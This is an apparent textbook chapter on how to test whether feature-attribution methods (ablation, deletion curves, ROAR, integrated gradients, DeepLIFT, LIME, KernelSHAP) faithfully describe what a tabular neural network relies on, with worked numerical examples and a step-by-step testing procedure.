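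Results on Syn3 may not be comparable between papers, because papers print different rules for it. In the version by Chen, Song and colleagues, the sine term is −100 sin(2x), which is larger than 5 in absolute value in about 97% of rows and usually outweighs the other three columns. A network could ignore those three and lose little accuracy, and a faithful score would then fail the test. The sine term in the table is close to −2x₇, similar in size to the other terms. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, print the rule without the outer exponential. That would give negative probabilities for some rows, so it is probably a misprint.

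### When the network has not learned the rule

Perfect recovery shows that a score matches the rule behind the data, but it shows what the network relies on only if the network has learned that rule. Chen, Song and colleagues wrote that they could "safely assume" this from the networks' error rates, but results from Oosterhuis and colleagues cast doubt on the assumption. On Syn1, Oosterhuis and colleagues trained one network on all eleven columns and another on only the two in the rule. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering of the rows. The network with two columns reached 0.700 and the one with eleven reached 0.578. If the second network had learned the rule and ignored the nine noise columns, it would also have reached 0.700. If it relied on some of the noise columns, a faithful score should give those columns importance,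 which a recovery test would count as an error.

Correlated columns make the problem worse. In the running example, the label is X1 + X3 plus noise, but suppose the trained network computes 0.9·X2 + X3. A faithful score picks X2 and X3, so its true positive rate and false discovery rate on the test are both 50%. A method that picked X1 and X3 would get a perfect result, even though the network ignores X1.

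INVASE is also limited as an explanation of an existing network. Its predictor learns from the true labels, not from another model's predictions, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing*. Good results on these data sets are therefore evidence of how well INVASE finds the rule in the data.

Setting a network's weights by hand closes the gap between data and network. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the most common operation inside a neuron. The network

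f = relu(X1) − relu(−X1) + relu(X3) − relu(−X3)

has four hidden neurons and computes exactly X1 + X3, with zero weight on X2. Replacing X1 by 0.9·X2 gives the network that relies on X2. A tester can run the scoring method on both networks with the same rows. A faithful score moves its weight from X1 to X2, and a score that stays the same describes the table instead of the network.

Two neurons are enough to build a switch. Let A and B be columns with values between 0 and 1, let S be 0 or 1, and set

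f = relu(A − S) + relu(B − (1 − S)).

Suppose a four-neuron network outputs A when S is 0 and B when S is 1. In a row with S = 0, a faithful local score gives credit to A, and also to S if A and B differ, but gives none to B. The right answer is known in such tests, but a method can pass them and still fail on a trained network with thousands of weights. These tests are therefore better for ruling methods out than for approving them.

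### Deletion curves

A deletion test works on the trained network itself and needs no artificial labels. The tester removes columns one at a time in order of their scores and records the accuracy after each removal. With a good ranking, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring columns are removed first and stay high for as long as possible when the lowest-scoring columns are removed first. The average accuracy across all steps summarizes the result.

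In the running example, accuracy is the share of the label's predictable variance that the model still explains. X1 + X3 has variance 2, so accuracy is 100% minus half the rise in squared error. The table covers four orders of removal, first for the fixed network f = X1 + X3 with removed columns replaced by their means, and then for a new network trained on the remaining columns. Each cell gives the accuracy after one, two and three removals.

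| Order of removal | Fixed network | Average | Retrained network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X3, X2 | 50, 0, 0 | 17 | 90.5, 40.5, 0 | 44 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 50, 0, 0 | 17 | 50, 40.5, 0 | 30 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 50, 50, 0 | 33 | 50, 50, 0 | 33 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 100, 50, 0 | 50 | 100, 50, 0 | 50 |

On the fixed network, the two faithful rankings tie for the lowest average. The ranking X3, X2, X1, which wrongly puts X2 above X1, gets 33%, the same as the average over all six orders. Every curve ends at the bottom whatever the ranking, so the test needs a random order as a baseline. The last row shows the curve for deleting the least relevant columns first under a faithful ranking.

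The curve tests only the order of the scores. Scores of 2, 0 and 2 for X1, X2 and X3 would produce the same deletions as scores of 2, 1.9 and 2.1 if the tie is broken by ranking X3 above X1, although the second set greatly overstates X2. When columns are redundant, the network's reliance on them can also go undetected until the last copy is deleted. The fixed network also has to make predictions for unrealistic rows, which causes the same problems as shuffling.

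### The replacement value

Filling the removed columns with something other than the mean changes the curve. With random values between −1 and 1, the first faithful ranking in the example gives accuracies of 33%, −33% and −33%, because the noise adds its own error. With shuffled values, it gives 0%, −100% and −100%. In this example the same rankings do best with every replacement, but that may not be true on real tables.

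In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested their method, AIM, on a version of the Adult census data with seven columns. For each row, they kept the three columns that each method ranked highest, replaced the other four, and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same. They compared two replacements, the column's mean and uniform noise between −1 and 1.

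| Method | Same prediction, mean (%) | Same prediction, noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | 99.0 | 86.3 |
| MAPLE | 91.7 | 81.5 |
| LIME | 86.6 | 83.3 |
| INVASE | 81.9 | 67.9 |

MAPLE and LIME, two methods that fit a simple model around each row, swap places in the ranking. AIM stays first, but its lead over the runner-up shrinks from about seven points to three. The model under test was a logistic regression, not a neural network, so the ranking can depend on the choice of replacement even when the model is very simple. The effect of fixed-size noise also depends on the scale of the column. In an unscaled age column, replacement values between −1 and 1 would give every adult an age of at most 1.

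Vo and colleagues also ran the opposite test, replacing the top three columns and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. LIME did better than MAPLE in this test with both replacements. Keeping the top columns tests whether they are sufficient for the prediction, while removing them tests whether they are necessary, and a ranking can do well on one test and poorly on the other. In the earlier example of duplicate diagnosis columns, neither column is necessary because either one is sufficient.

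A test is biased toward a method when both replace removed columns in the same way. Suppose the test measures the change in output after removing the single highest-ranked column. Single-column ablation ranks columns by this change, so no other method can score higher if the test uses the same replacement and the same rows. That result follows from the definitions and is not evidence of faithfulness.

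### Retraining after each deletion

Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to avoid unrealistic inputs by retraining. (They are a different group from the Hooker, Mentch and Zhou who studied permutation.) Their procedure, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, has four steps:

1. Rank the inputs of every example by the score.
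2. Replace a given share of the highest-ranked inputs with an uninformative value, in both the training and the test data.
3. Train a new network on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
4. Repeat the training five times, and then go on to the next share.

Comparing four methods at ten levels of removal takes 200 training runs. A fall in accuracy shows that the removed inputs held information that the remaining inputs could not replace. If accuracy does not fall, either the removed inputs were uninformative or the remaining inputs carried the same information. Sara Hooker and colleagues note that when several inputs are fully redundant, accuracy might not fall until the last of them is removed.

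Retraining changes how the example rankings compare. The order X1, X3, X2 is faithful to the network, but its average is 44%, worse than the 33% of the unfaithful order X3, X2, X1. Deleting X1 first has little effect because the new network learns to use X2 instead. ROAR therefore measures whether a ranking identifies information that is hard to replace, as retraining ablation does for a single column. A poor ROAR curve does not prove that a score misdescribes the original network.

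*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another bias, towards blurry attributions, in tests on images. This result may not apply to tables, because their columns have no equivalent of neighboring pixels for an attribution to blur across. Encoded selections, however, are as much of a problem for tables as for images.

### Selections that give away the label

A local method removes different columns from different rows, and the pattern of removals can itself carry information. Oosterhuis and colleagues illustrate this with two fair coins, coded as 0 or 1, whose sum is the label. Their selector works as follows:

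- If both coins are 1, it shows only the first coin.
- If exactly one coin is 1, it shows only the second coin.
- If both coins are 0, it shows nothing.

A model trained on the masked rows predicts the sum perfectly because the selector, which has access to both coins, encodes the sum in its choice of what to show. If the first coin is visible, the sum is 2. If the second is visible, the sum is 1, whatever that coin's value. If the row is empty, the sum is 0. The selector shows only 0.75 coins per row on average, even though the sum depends on both coins.

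In practice, selectors learn to encode information in their choice of features. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to choose one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor recognized 96% of the digits. An independent model given the same pixels recognized 11.4%, about the same as guessing. In Syn4 to Syn6, the switch column determines which rule applies, so it matters in every row. INVASE selected it in only 38% to 47% of rows, and L2X in 24% to 62%. The selector can read the switch and choose the columns for the rule that applies, and the predictor can infer the rule from that choice. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the selector and predictor are trained together with a penalty on the number of selected columns, the preferred solution leaves the switch out.

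High accuracy from a few selected columns is therefore not evidence that the selection is faithful. ROAR does not detect the problem, because the retrained network can also learn the code. EVAL-X, the independent model in the digit experiment, avoids it by training on rows with inputs hidden at random, half of them on average. Which inputs are hidden does not depend on the row's values, so there is no code to learn, and the same model can judge any selection. On Syn4, the area under the ROC curve for INVASE's selections fell from 0.803 with its own predictor to 0.740 with EVAL-X. For REAL-X, a selector that Jethani and colleagues trained against the same kind of independent predictor, the area fell only from 0.782 to 0.774.

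REAL-X selected the switch column in every row, but its training does not completely rule out codes. Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated the best possible accuracy for each number of selected columns on a small problem with ten binary columns. REAL-X, L2X and INVASE all exceeded it, which is possible only with leakage. Oosterhuis and colleagues also prove that a selector is free of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values that selection shows. A global ranking meets this condition because it removes the same columns from every row.

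EVAL-X estimates how well the selected columns predict the label, so it tests whether a score is faithful to the data. Training the evaluator on a network's outputs instead of the labels would test whether the score is faithful to that network.

### Small perturbations

OpenXAI, a set of benchmarks that Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues released in 2022, includes a measure that adds small random noise to the columns a method ranks highest and records the average absolute change in the output. A larger change indicates more faithful scores. A companion measure adds the noise to all the other columns, where a smaller change is better.

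Suppose f = X1 + X3 and each perturbation adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Perturbing X1 and X3 together changes the output by 0.113 on average, while perturbing X2 does not change it. If a method wrongly ranks X2 and X3 highest, the mistake shows up in both measures: perturbing the two top-ranked features changes the output by only 0.080 on average, and perturbing the lowest-ranked feature, now X1, changes it by 0.080 rather than 0.

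Tests that use small changes have an advantage over deletion because they keep rows close to real ones. But they measure how steep the function is near a row, and a network can rely on a column even where small changes to it have no effect. For example, if a network uses age only to refuse applicants under 21, adding a few months of noise to a 40-year-old's age doesn't change the prediction. The tests would record no reliance on age, even though the network would have refused the same applicant at 20. They also tend to favor gradient scores, which measure the same slopes.

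For logistic regressions, OpenXAI also compares scores with the model's coefficients. This comparison is exact only if the score is meant to be a slope. In the example, the coefficients are 1, 0 and 1, but in a row with X1 = 0.1 and X3 = 2, X1 contributes 0.1 to the output and X3 contributes 2. A score that ranks X3 far above X1 in this row correctly describes their contributions, but it would still lose points because their coefficients are equal.

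### Agreement with another score

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers often compare a new score with an established one. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (d(d² − 1)),

where dⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of column j and d is the number of columns. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The rankings X1, X3, X2 and X1, X2, X3 have a correlation of 0.5.

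Explanations of the same prediction often conflict, which Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022. They compared methods by the overlap of their top features and by the order and sign of their scores. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues summarize this work as showing that well-motivated methods often disagree about tabular models and that there is no principled basis for choosing between them. That conclusion is too strong where the methods answer different questions. If one method gives X2 a score of zero and another gives it a positive score because X2 predicts the label, the user can choose the method that answers their question.

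Agreement between two methods is not decisive evidence of faithfulness either. If both follow the correlations between columns, both will give X2 a positive score, and their rankings may match perfectly even though neither describes the network. Agreement with SHAP, the most common family of Shapley estimates, has the same weakness, in addition to the problem of shared replacement values.

Comparing scores with those from a different model is an even weaker test. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on table rows written as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". To explain its predictions, they removed whole columns from the text in up to 800 combinations and measured how similar each prediction was to the one for the full row. A column's score is the average similarity when the column is present, minus the average when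 it is absent. As a "proxy ground truth", they used SHAP scores from XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees trained on the same kind of data. On the 14 columns of the Adult dataset, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.65.

A correlation of 0.65 cannot show whether TabSHAP is faithful. The language model and the trees may rely on different columns, in which case faithful scores for the two models should differ. Chaudhary and colleagues explain the gap this way, noting that the language model's scores favor columns rich in text, such as occupation, while the trees favor exact numbers, such as weekly hours. But errors in TabSHAP could also produce the gap. A correlation of 1 would be just as ambiguous, because TabSHAP might have missed real differences between the models.

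TabSHAP's deletion test is better evidence than the comparison that treated the trees' ranking as ground truth, because it uses the language model itself. The test removed up to ten columns per row and tracked the probability of the original prediction. The probability fell faster when columns were removed in TabSHAP's order than in a random order or the trees' order, which served here as a baseline. Part of TabSHAP's advantage may come from the test removing columns the same way the method does when it computes the scores. The method also subtracts the lowest score in each row from all the scores in that row, so one column always gets exactly zero, however much the model relies on it.

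### A comparison on relational databases

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues compared agreement and deletion results side by side for their networks on linked tables, where a column can affect a prediction through a chain of links. The four databases cover clinical trials, physics papers, Formula 1 races and social events, with between 21 and 140 columns each. For each of the eight tasks they used two kinds of network, one that passes messages between linked rows and one based on a transformer. They then applied four methods to each network:

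- single-column ablation
- Shapley values estimated by adding columns in random orders
- Shapley values estimated by Kernel SHAP, with 3,000 combinations of columns
- mask learning, which searches for a small set of columns sufficient to preserve the predictions

Agreement between the methods depended more on whether the task was regression or classification than on the kind of network. Mask learning often differed from the other three methods, even in regression. It gave many columns its maximum score, so alphabetical order sometimes determined the top column.

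The two Shapley estimates disagreed on some tasks, including predicting trial outcomes, even after each seemed to have converged. Both estimate the same quantity, so at least one must have been wrong. Kernel SHAP took far less time than random orders, with a median speed-up of 37 times.

The measure of agreement takes the top k columns of two rankings and divides the distance between these two lists by the distance between two lists with no column in common. Two lists with no column in common cannot exist once k exceeds half the columns. Two random rankings of all the columns would have a similarity of about 0.67 by this formula, compared with about 0.19 for the top fifth of 140 columns. Part of the rise in agreement that Levi-Yosefi and colleagues observed at larger k therefore comes from the formula.

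The deletion tests measured how much the output changed after removing the top-ranked columns and after keeping only those columns. Methods with similar rankings generally got similar results, but some methods with different rankings did too. In predicting the number of patients with serious adverse events, Kernel SHAP and mask learning had a similarity of 0.68 for the top fifth of columns, yet their deletion results were nearly the same. More than one ranking can therefore get a good deletion result, so a good result does not prove that any single column is ranked correctly. The tests also put mask learning at a disadvantage because they used the same replacement values as ablation and both Shapley estimates, but different ones from mask learning.

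### Random weights and random seeds

One simple check replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and computes the scores again. If the scores hardly change, they do not depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for images in 2018. Jethani and colleagues cite the 2018 finding that even networks with random weights can yield explanations that look acceptable, which is a good reason not to judge scores by eye.

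Passing the weight-randomization check proves little, since a score can respond to the weights and still be wrong. For example, a perfect ranking in reverse order would change with the weights just as much as the original. Failing the check is more informative, but it doesn't always mean the score is unfaithful. An unscaled income column, with values in the tens of thousands, can dominate the output of a random network as well as a trained one, and a faithful score would then rank it first in both.

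Stability tests recalculate the scores to see how much they vary. If the network stays the same and only the method's random seed changes, the variation is the method's sampling error, and a large amount is a defect. Variation between networks trained with different seeds is harder to interpret, because the networks may rely on each feature to different degrees. In that case, the average of their scores might not describe any of them.

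A method's settings can affect its explanations as much as the random seed does. Vo and colleagues trained L2X to choose 5, 10 or 20 words from film reviews. In one review, L2X chose "amazing" when it picked 5 or 20 words, but not when it picked 10. Across the reviews, the chosen words preserved between 83% and 85% of predictions at all three settings, so a deletion-style test did not detect the inconsistency.

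A score can also be stable and wrong. Each column's correlation with the label is the same for every network trained on a table. In the running example, this score places X2 only slightly below X1 and X3, although the network doesn't use X2.

### A procedure for testing any score

The following procedure tests whether a score reflects one trained network's reliance. It needs retraining only in the last step.

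1. Save the network and set aside test rows that played no part in training. Combine the scores of all inputs that come from one column, and always change those inputs together.
2. Choose two strongly correlated columns from the real table and build a small network by hand that uses only one of them. Run the scoring method on it with real rows. If the unused column gets more than sampling error can explain, the method does not measure reliance. For a local score, also try the two-neuron switch. A score read from a particular part of the network, such as an attention weight, needs a hand-set network with that part in it.
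3. Compute the score ten times on the trained network with different random seeds, if the method involves chance. Increase the number of samples until the top columns keep their places.
4. Randomize the network's weights and compute the score again. If the ranking stays much the same, check whether scaling explains it before going on.
5. Draw deletion curves for the fixed network, once with the highest-ranked columns first and once with the lowest-ranked first. Compare them with the average of at least 20 random orders and with the order from permutation importance. Use two replacements, at least one of which the scoring method does not use itself. Record changes in the output as well as in accuracy, because a network can rely on a column that does not help it predict.
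6. Compare the distribution of predictions before and after the deletions. If extreme values appear, repeat the comparison with small perturbations, and treat columns that move together as a block.
7. Train at least five more networks with different seeds, score each one and repeat step 5 on it. Report the spread separately from the sampling error in step 3.

A score that fails step 2 is unsuitable for an audit, even if it does well in later steps. If a score's ranking beats the random orders with one replacement but not with the other, the evidence for the score depends on the replacement. If the score does no better than permutation importance, which is easy to compute, a practitioner has little reason to use it for a global ranking.

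## Gradient and Shapley-value scores computed after training

Permutation importance ranks the columns for a whole dataset, but a bank that refuses an applicant may have to explain that one decision. Gradient methods, LIME and Shapley values give local scores, which apply to a single row. They are computed after training and need no special parts in the network. Averaging the absolute values of the scores over many rows gives a global ranking. Most of these methods compare the row with a reference, such as an average applicant, and changing the reference can alter the scores more than changing the method does.

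### Gradient times input

The gradient of a network is a list of slopes, one per input. The slope ∂f/∂xⱼ is the rate at which the output changes when xⱼ alone changes slightly, and software computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the input's value:

GI(j) = xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ.

In the running example, f = X1 + X3 has slopes of 1, 0 and 1 in X1, X2 and X3 everywhere. The scores for the row (1, 1, 1) are therefore also 1, 0 and 1.

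The slopes of a real network vary from row to row, and the slope at one row can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the example f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x gets no credit, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A feature can also get too much credit. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a neuron that outputs 0 up to x = 10 and x − 10 beyond that. Just above 10 the output is almost 0, but multiplying the slope by the input gives x a score of about 10.

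Shrikumar and colleagues also point out that gradient times input implicitly compares the row with an input of all zeros. Zero is the mean of a standardised column, but in a column of ages in years it represents a newborn. If a network adds 0.1 to its output for each year of age and the mean age is 40, gradient times input gives a 40-year-old's age a score of 4 when the inputs are raw ages and 0 when they are standardised, although the predictions are identical.

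Gradient times input always gives a score of 0 to an input whose value is 0, which is a serious problem for yes/no columns. For example, the two-neuron switch, f = relu(A − S) + relu(B − (1 − S)), outputs 0.8 when S = 0, A = 0.8 and B = 0.3. Changing S to 1 would lower the output to 0.3, yet S scores 0.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the slopes along a straight line from a baseline row x′ to the row x:

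IG(j) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In practice, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline row, such as the mean of every column.
2. Place 20 to 300 evenly spaced points on the line from the baseline to the row.
3. Compute the gradient at each point and average the slopes for each input.
4. Multiply each average by the difference between the row's value and the baseline's value.

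For the function that flattens at 1, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the full change in the function. The exact scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This provides a check on the calculation, because if the computed scores don't add up to this difference, step 2 needs more points.

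Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how it is divided among the columns. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Shapley values give each column 0.5. They consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. But returning x₂ to its baseline would lower the output from 1 to 0 even though its integrated-gradients score is 0, so a score of 0 from this method does not show that the prediction is independent of a column.

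The choice of baseline changes the scores even for a linear network. For the row (1, 1, 1), a baseline of column means gives X1, X2 and X3 scores of 1, 0 and 1. The baseline (−1, −1, −1) gives 2, 0 and 2, and (1, 0, 0) gives 0, 0 and 1. X2 gets 0 each time because its slope is zero everywhere. X1 also gets 0 with the last baseline, but only because its value there is the same as in the row.

### DeepLIFT

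DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also explains the difference from a reference, but it uses only the two endpoints:

1. Run the network on the reference and on the row, and record the output of every neuron both times.
2. For each neuron, divide the change in its output by the change in its input. This ratio, the multiplier, replaces the slope.
3. Combine the multipliers backwards through the layers, as in an ordinary gradient calculation.
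4. Multiply the result for each input by that input's difference from the reference.

In 1 − relu(1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 changes the relu's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The multiplier is 0.5, so x again gets a score of 1, this time from a single backward pass.

The division in step 2 is the Rescale rule. If a network computes the minimum of two inputs as x₁ − relu(x₁ − x₂), this rule gives all the credit to the smaller input. The RevealCancel rule, which separates positive from negative contributions, gives each input half the credit, as Shapley values do.

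Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. A network's reliance on a feature depends only on the function it computes, so at least one set of scores must be unfaithful. Integrated gradients cannot have this problem because it uses only the function's gradients.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the network's predictions around one row. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyzed the default version for numerical columns:

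1. Divide each column into four bins at its quartiles.
2. Create artificial rows. For each column, pick one of the four bins at random and draw a value within it from a truncated normal distribution.
3. Record a 1 for each column whose new value falls in the same bin as the original value, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Run the network on the artificial rows, and give more weight to rows that share more bins with the original.
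5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the network's output from the zeros and ones. Its coefficients are the scores.

A LIME score therefore describes a range, such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000". Garreau and von Luxburg prove that columns the network ignores score 0, apart from sampling noise, and that a linear network's scores are proportional to its coefficients once the bins are fixed. In the row (1, 1, 1), X1, X2 and X3 score about 1.8, 0 and 1.8.

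The bins make the scores jump. The upper quartile of X1 is 0.674, so X1's score is about 1.8 for every value above that and about 0.4 just below it, although the network's slope never changes. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) also reports that binning breaks the obvious link between LIME and the gradient. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that some choices of the weighting in step 4 can reduce a coefficient to zero. LIME's artificial rows aren't very local, since every bin of every column is equally likely before weighting.

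### Categories, embeddings and the choice of baseline

A gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input, but a categorical feature such as occupation can't change by a small amount. If occupation is one-hot encoded, gradient times input gives every inactive category a score of 0 and gives the active category the gradient with respect to its own input. That gradient is an estimate of how the output would change if the input took a fractional value, which the network never received in training. If occupation is encoded as an integer instead, the category with code 0 always scores 0.

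Integrated gradients has the same difficulty along its whole path. Between the baseline "managerial" and the row "clerical", the network receives inputs such as 40% clerical and 60% managerial. With embeddings, the path passes through vectors that belong to no category. Adding up the scores within each embedding gives one score per column, but that score still depends on gradients at meaningless inputs. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule avoids the intermediate points if the reference contains a real category. LIME and Shapley values can replace the whole category before encoding, so every substituted value is a valid category.

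Numerical columns can cause similar trouble in a network like RealMLP, which expands each scaled value into four inputs. A straight line through the space of those four inputs passes through combinations that no value in the column produces. The line should instead run through the scaled value, before the small network expands it.

Choosing a meaningful baseline is harder for tables than for images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a neutral prediction, such as a black image, but tables have no equivalent. An all-zero row may describe a newborn with no occupation, and column means create impossible mixtures of categories, as they do in ablation. Even a plausible average can hide a column's effect. Suppose a network's predicted risk includes the term B², where B is standardised blood pressure. For a patient with average blood pressure, a mean baseline gives the column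 a score of 0. But B² averages 1 across all patients, so this patient's blood pressure lowers the predicted risk by 1 relative to that average.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what the difference should be measured against. A bank explaining a refusal might use typical approved applicants. It can also average the scores over many real rows used as baselines, as expected gradients does with integrated gradients and DeepSHAP does with DeepLIFT. This gives a mean score of −1 for the blood pressure above and avoids relying on one arbitrary person as the baseline.

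### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. For a network, the players are the columns, and v(S) is the expected output when only the values of the columns in a set S are known. In a table with d columns, column j gets

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when column j becomes known. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the columns in S come before j.

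Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, list four axioms that only the Shapley formula satisfies. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Columns with the same effect on every v(S) get the same value, and a column that never changes v gets 0. If v is a weighted sum of several games, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of those games' Shapley values. These axioms apply to v, not the network, so a column that the network ignores can get a nonzero value if it changes v.

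An exact calculation needs v for every set of columns, which is 16,384 sets for the 14 columns of the Adult data. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, estimates the values from a sample of sets:

1. Choose some background rows, for example 100 rows of training data.
2. Draw a set S of columns to keep.
3. Copy the values of those columns from the row being explained, fill the other columns from each background row in turn, and average the network's outputs. This average estimates v(S).
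4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many sets.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts v(S) from zeros and ones showing which columns S contains. Constrain its intercept to equal the average prediction and its total to equal f(x).

The regression weights each set by

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights and all possible sets, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With 14 columns, a set of one column has 924 times the weight of a set of seven. The cost is high, since 3,000 sets and 100 background rows require 300,000 predictions to explain one applicant.

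### Independent or conditional draws

Step 3 fills the absent columns without regard to the present ones, which gives interventional Shapley values. Drawing the absent columns from rows with similar values in the present columns instead gives conditional Shapley values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two definitions give the same values only when the columns are independent.

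In the running example, X3 adds 1 to the expected output no matter which other columns are known. The table shows the rest of the calculation for the row (1, 1, 1).

| Known columns | Expected output, independent draws | Expected output, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| X1 and X2 | 1 | 1 |

With independent draws, X1 adds 1 in either order and X2 adds nothing, so the interventional Shapley values are 1, 0 and 1. With conditional draws, knowing that X2 is 1 raises the expected value of X1 to 0.9. X2 therefore adds 0.9 if it comes before X1 and nothing if it comes after, an average of 0.45. X1 adds 1 if it comes before X2 and 0.1 if it comes after, an average of 0.55. The conditional Shapley values are 0.55, 0.45 and 1, so X2 gets almost half of X1's credit even though the network ignores X2.

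The hand-set network that computes 0.9·X2 + X3 makes a useful second test, because it ignores X1 instead.

| Network | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| X1 + X3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.55, 0.45, 1 |
| 0.9·X2 + X3 | 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.405, 0.495, 1 |

The interventional credit moves entirely from X1 to X2, as it should if the score is faithful. The conditional values barely change, so they cannot show which of the two columns a network uses.

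Conditional values are also harder to compute, because the software must estimate how the absent columns depend on the present ones for every set of present columns. Olsen and Christensen describe two approaches. One draws realistic values for the absent columns from a model of the columns. The other trains a regression to predict the network's output from the present columns alone, or uses a pretrained tabular model to avoid that training. With 14 columns, training a separate regression for each set of present columns would require more than 16,000 regressions.

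### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, then assumed that features are independent to make the calculation practical. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this simplified version is the correct definition. They reason that a network's inputs cause its output, however features such as age, income and health affect one another in the world. Measuring an input's effect therefore requires setting its value without changing the distribution of the other inputs. Sampling the other inputs conditional on that value would mix its effect with the effects of inputs that are statistically dependent on it.

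Janzing and colleagues give an example with two binary columns that are always equal and a function f = x₁. When both columns are 1, conditional Shapley values give each of them 0.25, so the unused column gets as much credit as the used one. They therefore warn against trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates. In their argument, intervening means changing the program's input, not changing the applicant.

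Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional values in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They say that two models with identical predictions on all realistic rows should get the same explanation, even if their formulas differ. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional Shapley value for sex fell to zero, but its conditional values stayed similar.

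Frye and colleagues regard the zero as concealment, because the second network treats men and women almost exactly as the first does. But if the second network's output does not change when only sex changes, zero is the faithful score. It would still mislead an auditor looking for discrimination through proxies such as marital status. With conditional values, that auditor would see signs of possible discrimination but could not tell whether the network used sex itself or a proxy.

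Frye and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, and then trained 1,024 forests, one for each subset of the ten columns. The original forest's conditional values matched Shapley values computed from the accuracy of the retrained forests. This supports the view that when a model is very accurate, its conditional values measure the information in the data, as retraining does.

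Chen and colleagues accept both definitions, and their loan and gene experiments show that each succeeds at a different task. They also tried a compromise on the gene data using Elastic Net regression, which spreads its weights over a group of correlated genes, whereas Lasso regression tends to pick one gene from the group. Interventional values for the Elastic Net model therefore spread credit among correlated genes without conditional draws. A scientist can thus get broader credit by changing the model, and the scores still describe that model faithfully.

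### Spliced rows and hidden bias

Interventional Shapley values can depend on the network's output for unrealistic rows, because step 3 of KernelSHAP combines values from different people. Borgonovo and colleagues count SHAP among the methods with the same extrapolation problem as unrestricted permutation. For the network that computes X1 + X3 but adds 3 whenever X1 and X2 differ by 2 or more, the interventional Shapley values of X1 and X2 in the realistic row (2, 1.5, 1) are 2.29 and −0.29. Integrated gradients from the column means gives 2 and 0, because the straight path from the means to the row never reaches the region where the network adds 3.

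Frye and colleagues measured how often such errors change an explanation. They generated rows with 20 correlated columns and made 1% of the rows outliers by breaking the correlations in the first five columns. A tree-based outlier detector found all the outliers. An explanation counted as correct if those five columns had the five highest Shapley values. Interventional values gave wrong explanations for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The interventional calculation had created artificial outliers by combining values from different rows, and it compared each real outlier with these. Conditional values gave wrong explanations far less often. This is strong evidence against independent draws in tables with tight correlations, although the size of the error will differ for a neural network.

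Someone can also exploit the unrealistic rows to hide how a classifier decides. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed on three real datasets that both methods can give harmless-looking explanations for a classifier that decides purely by race or gender. A regulator who has only these explanations could approve the classifier.

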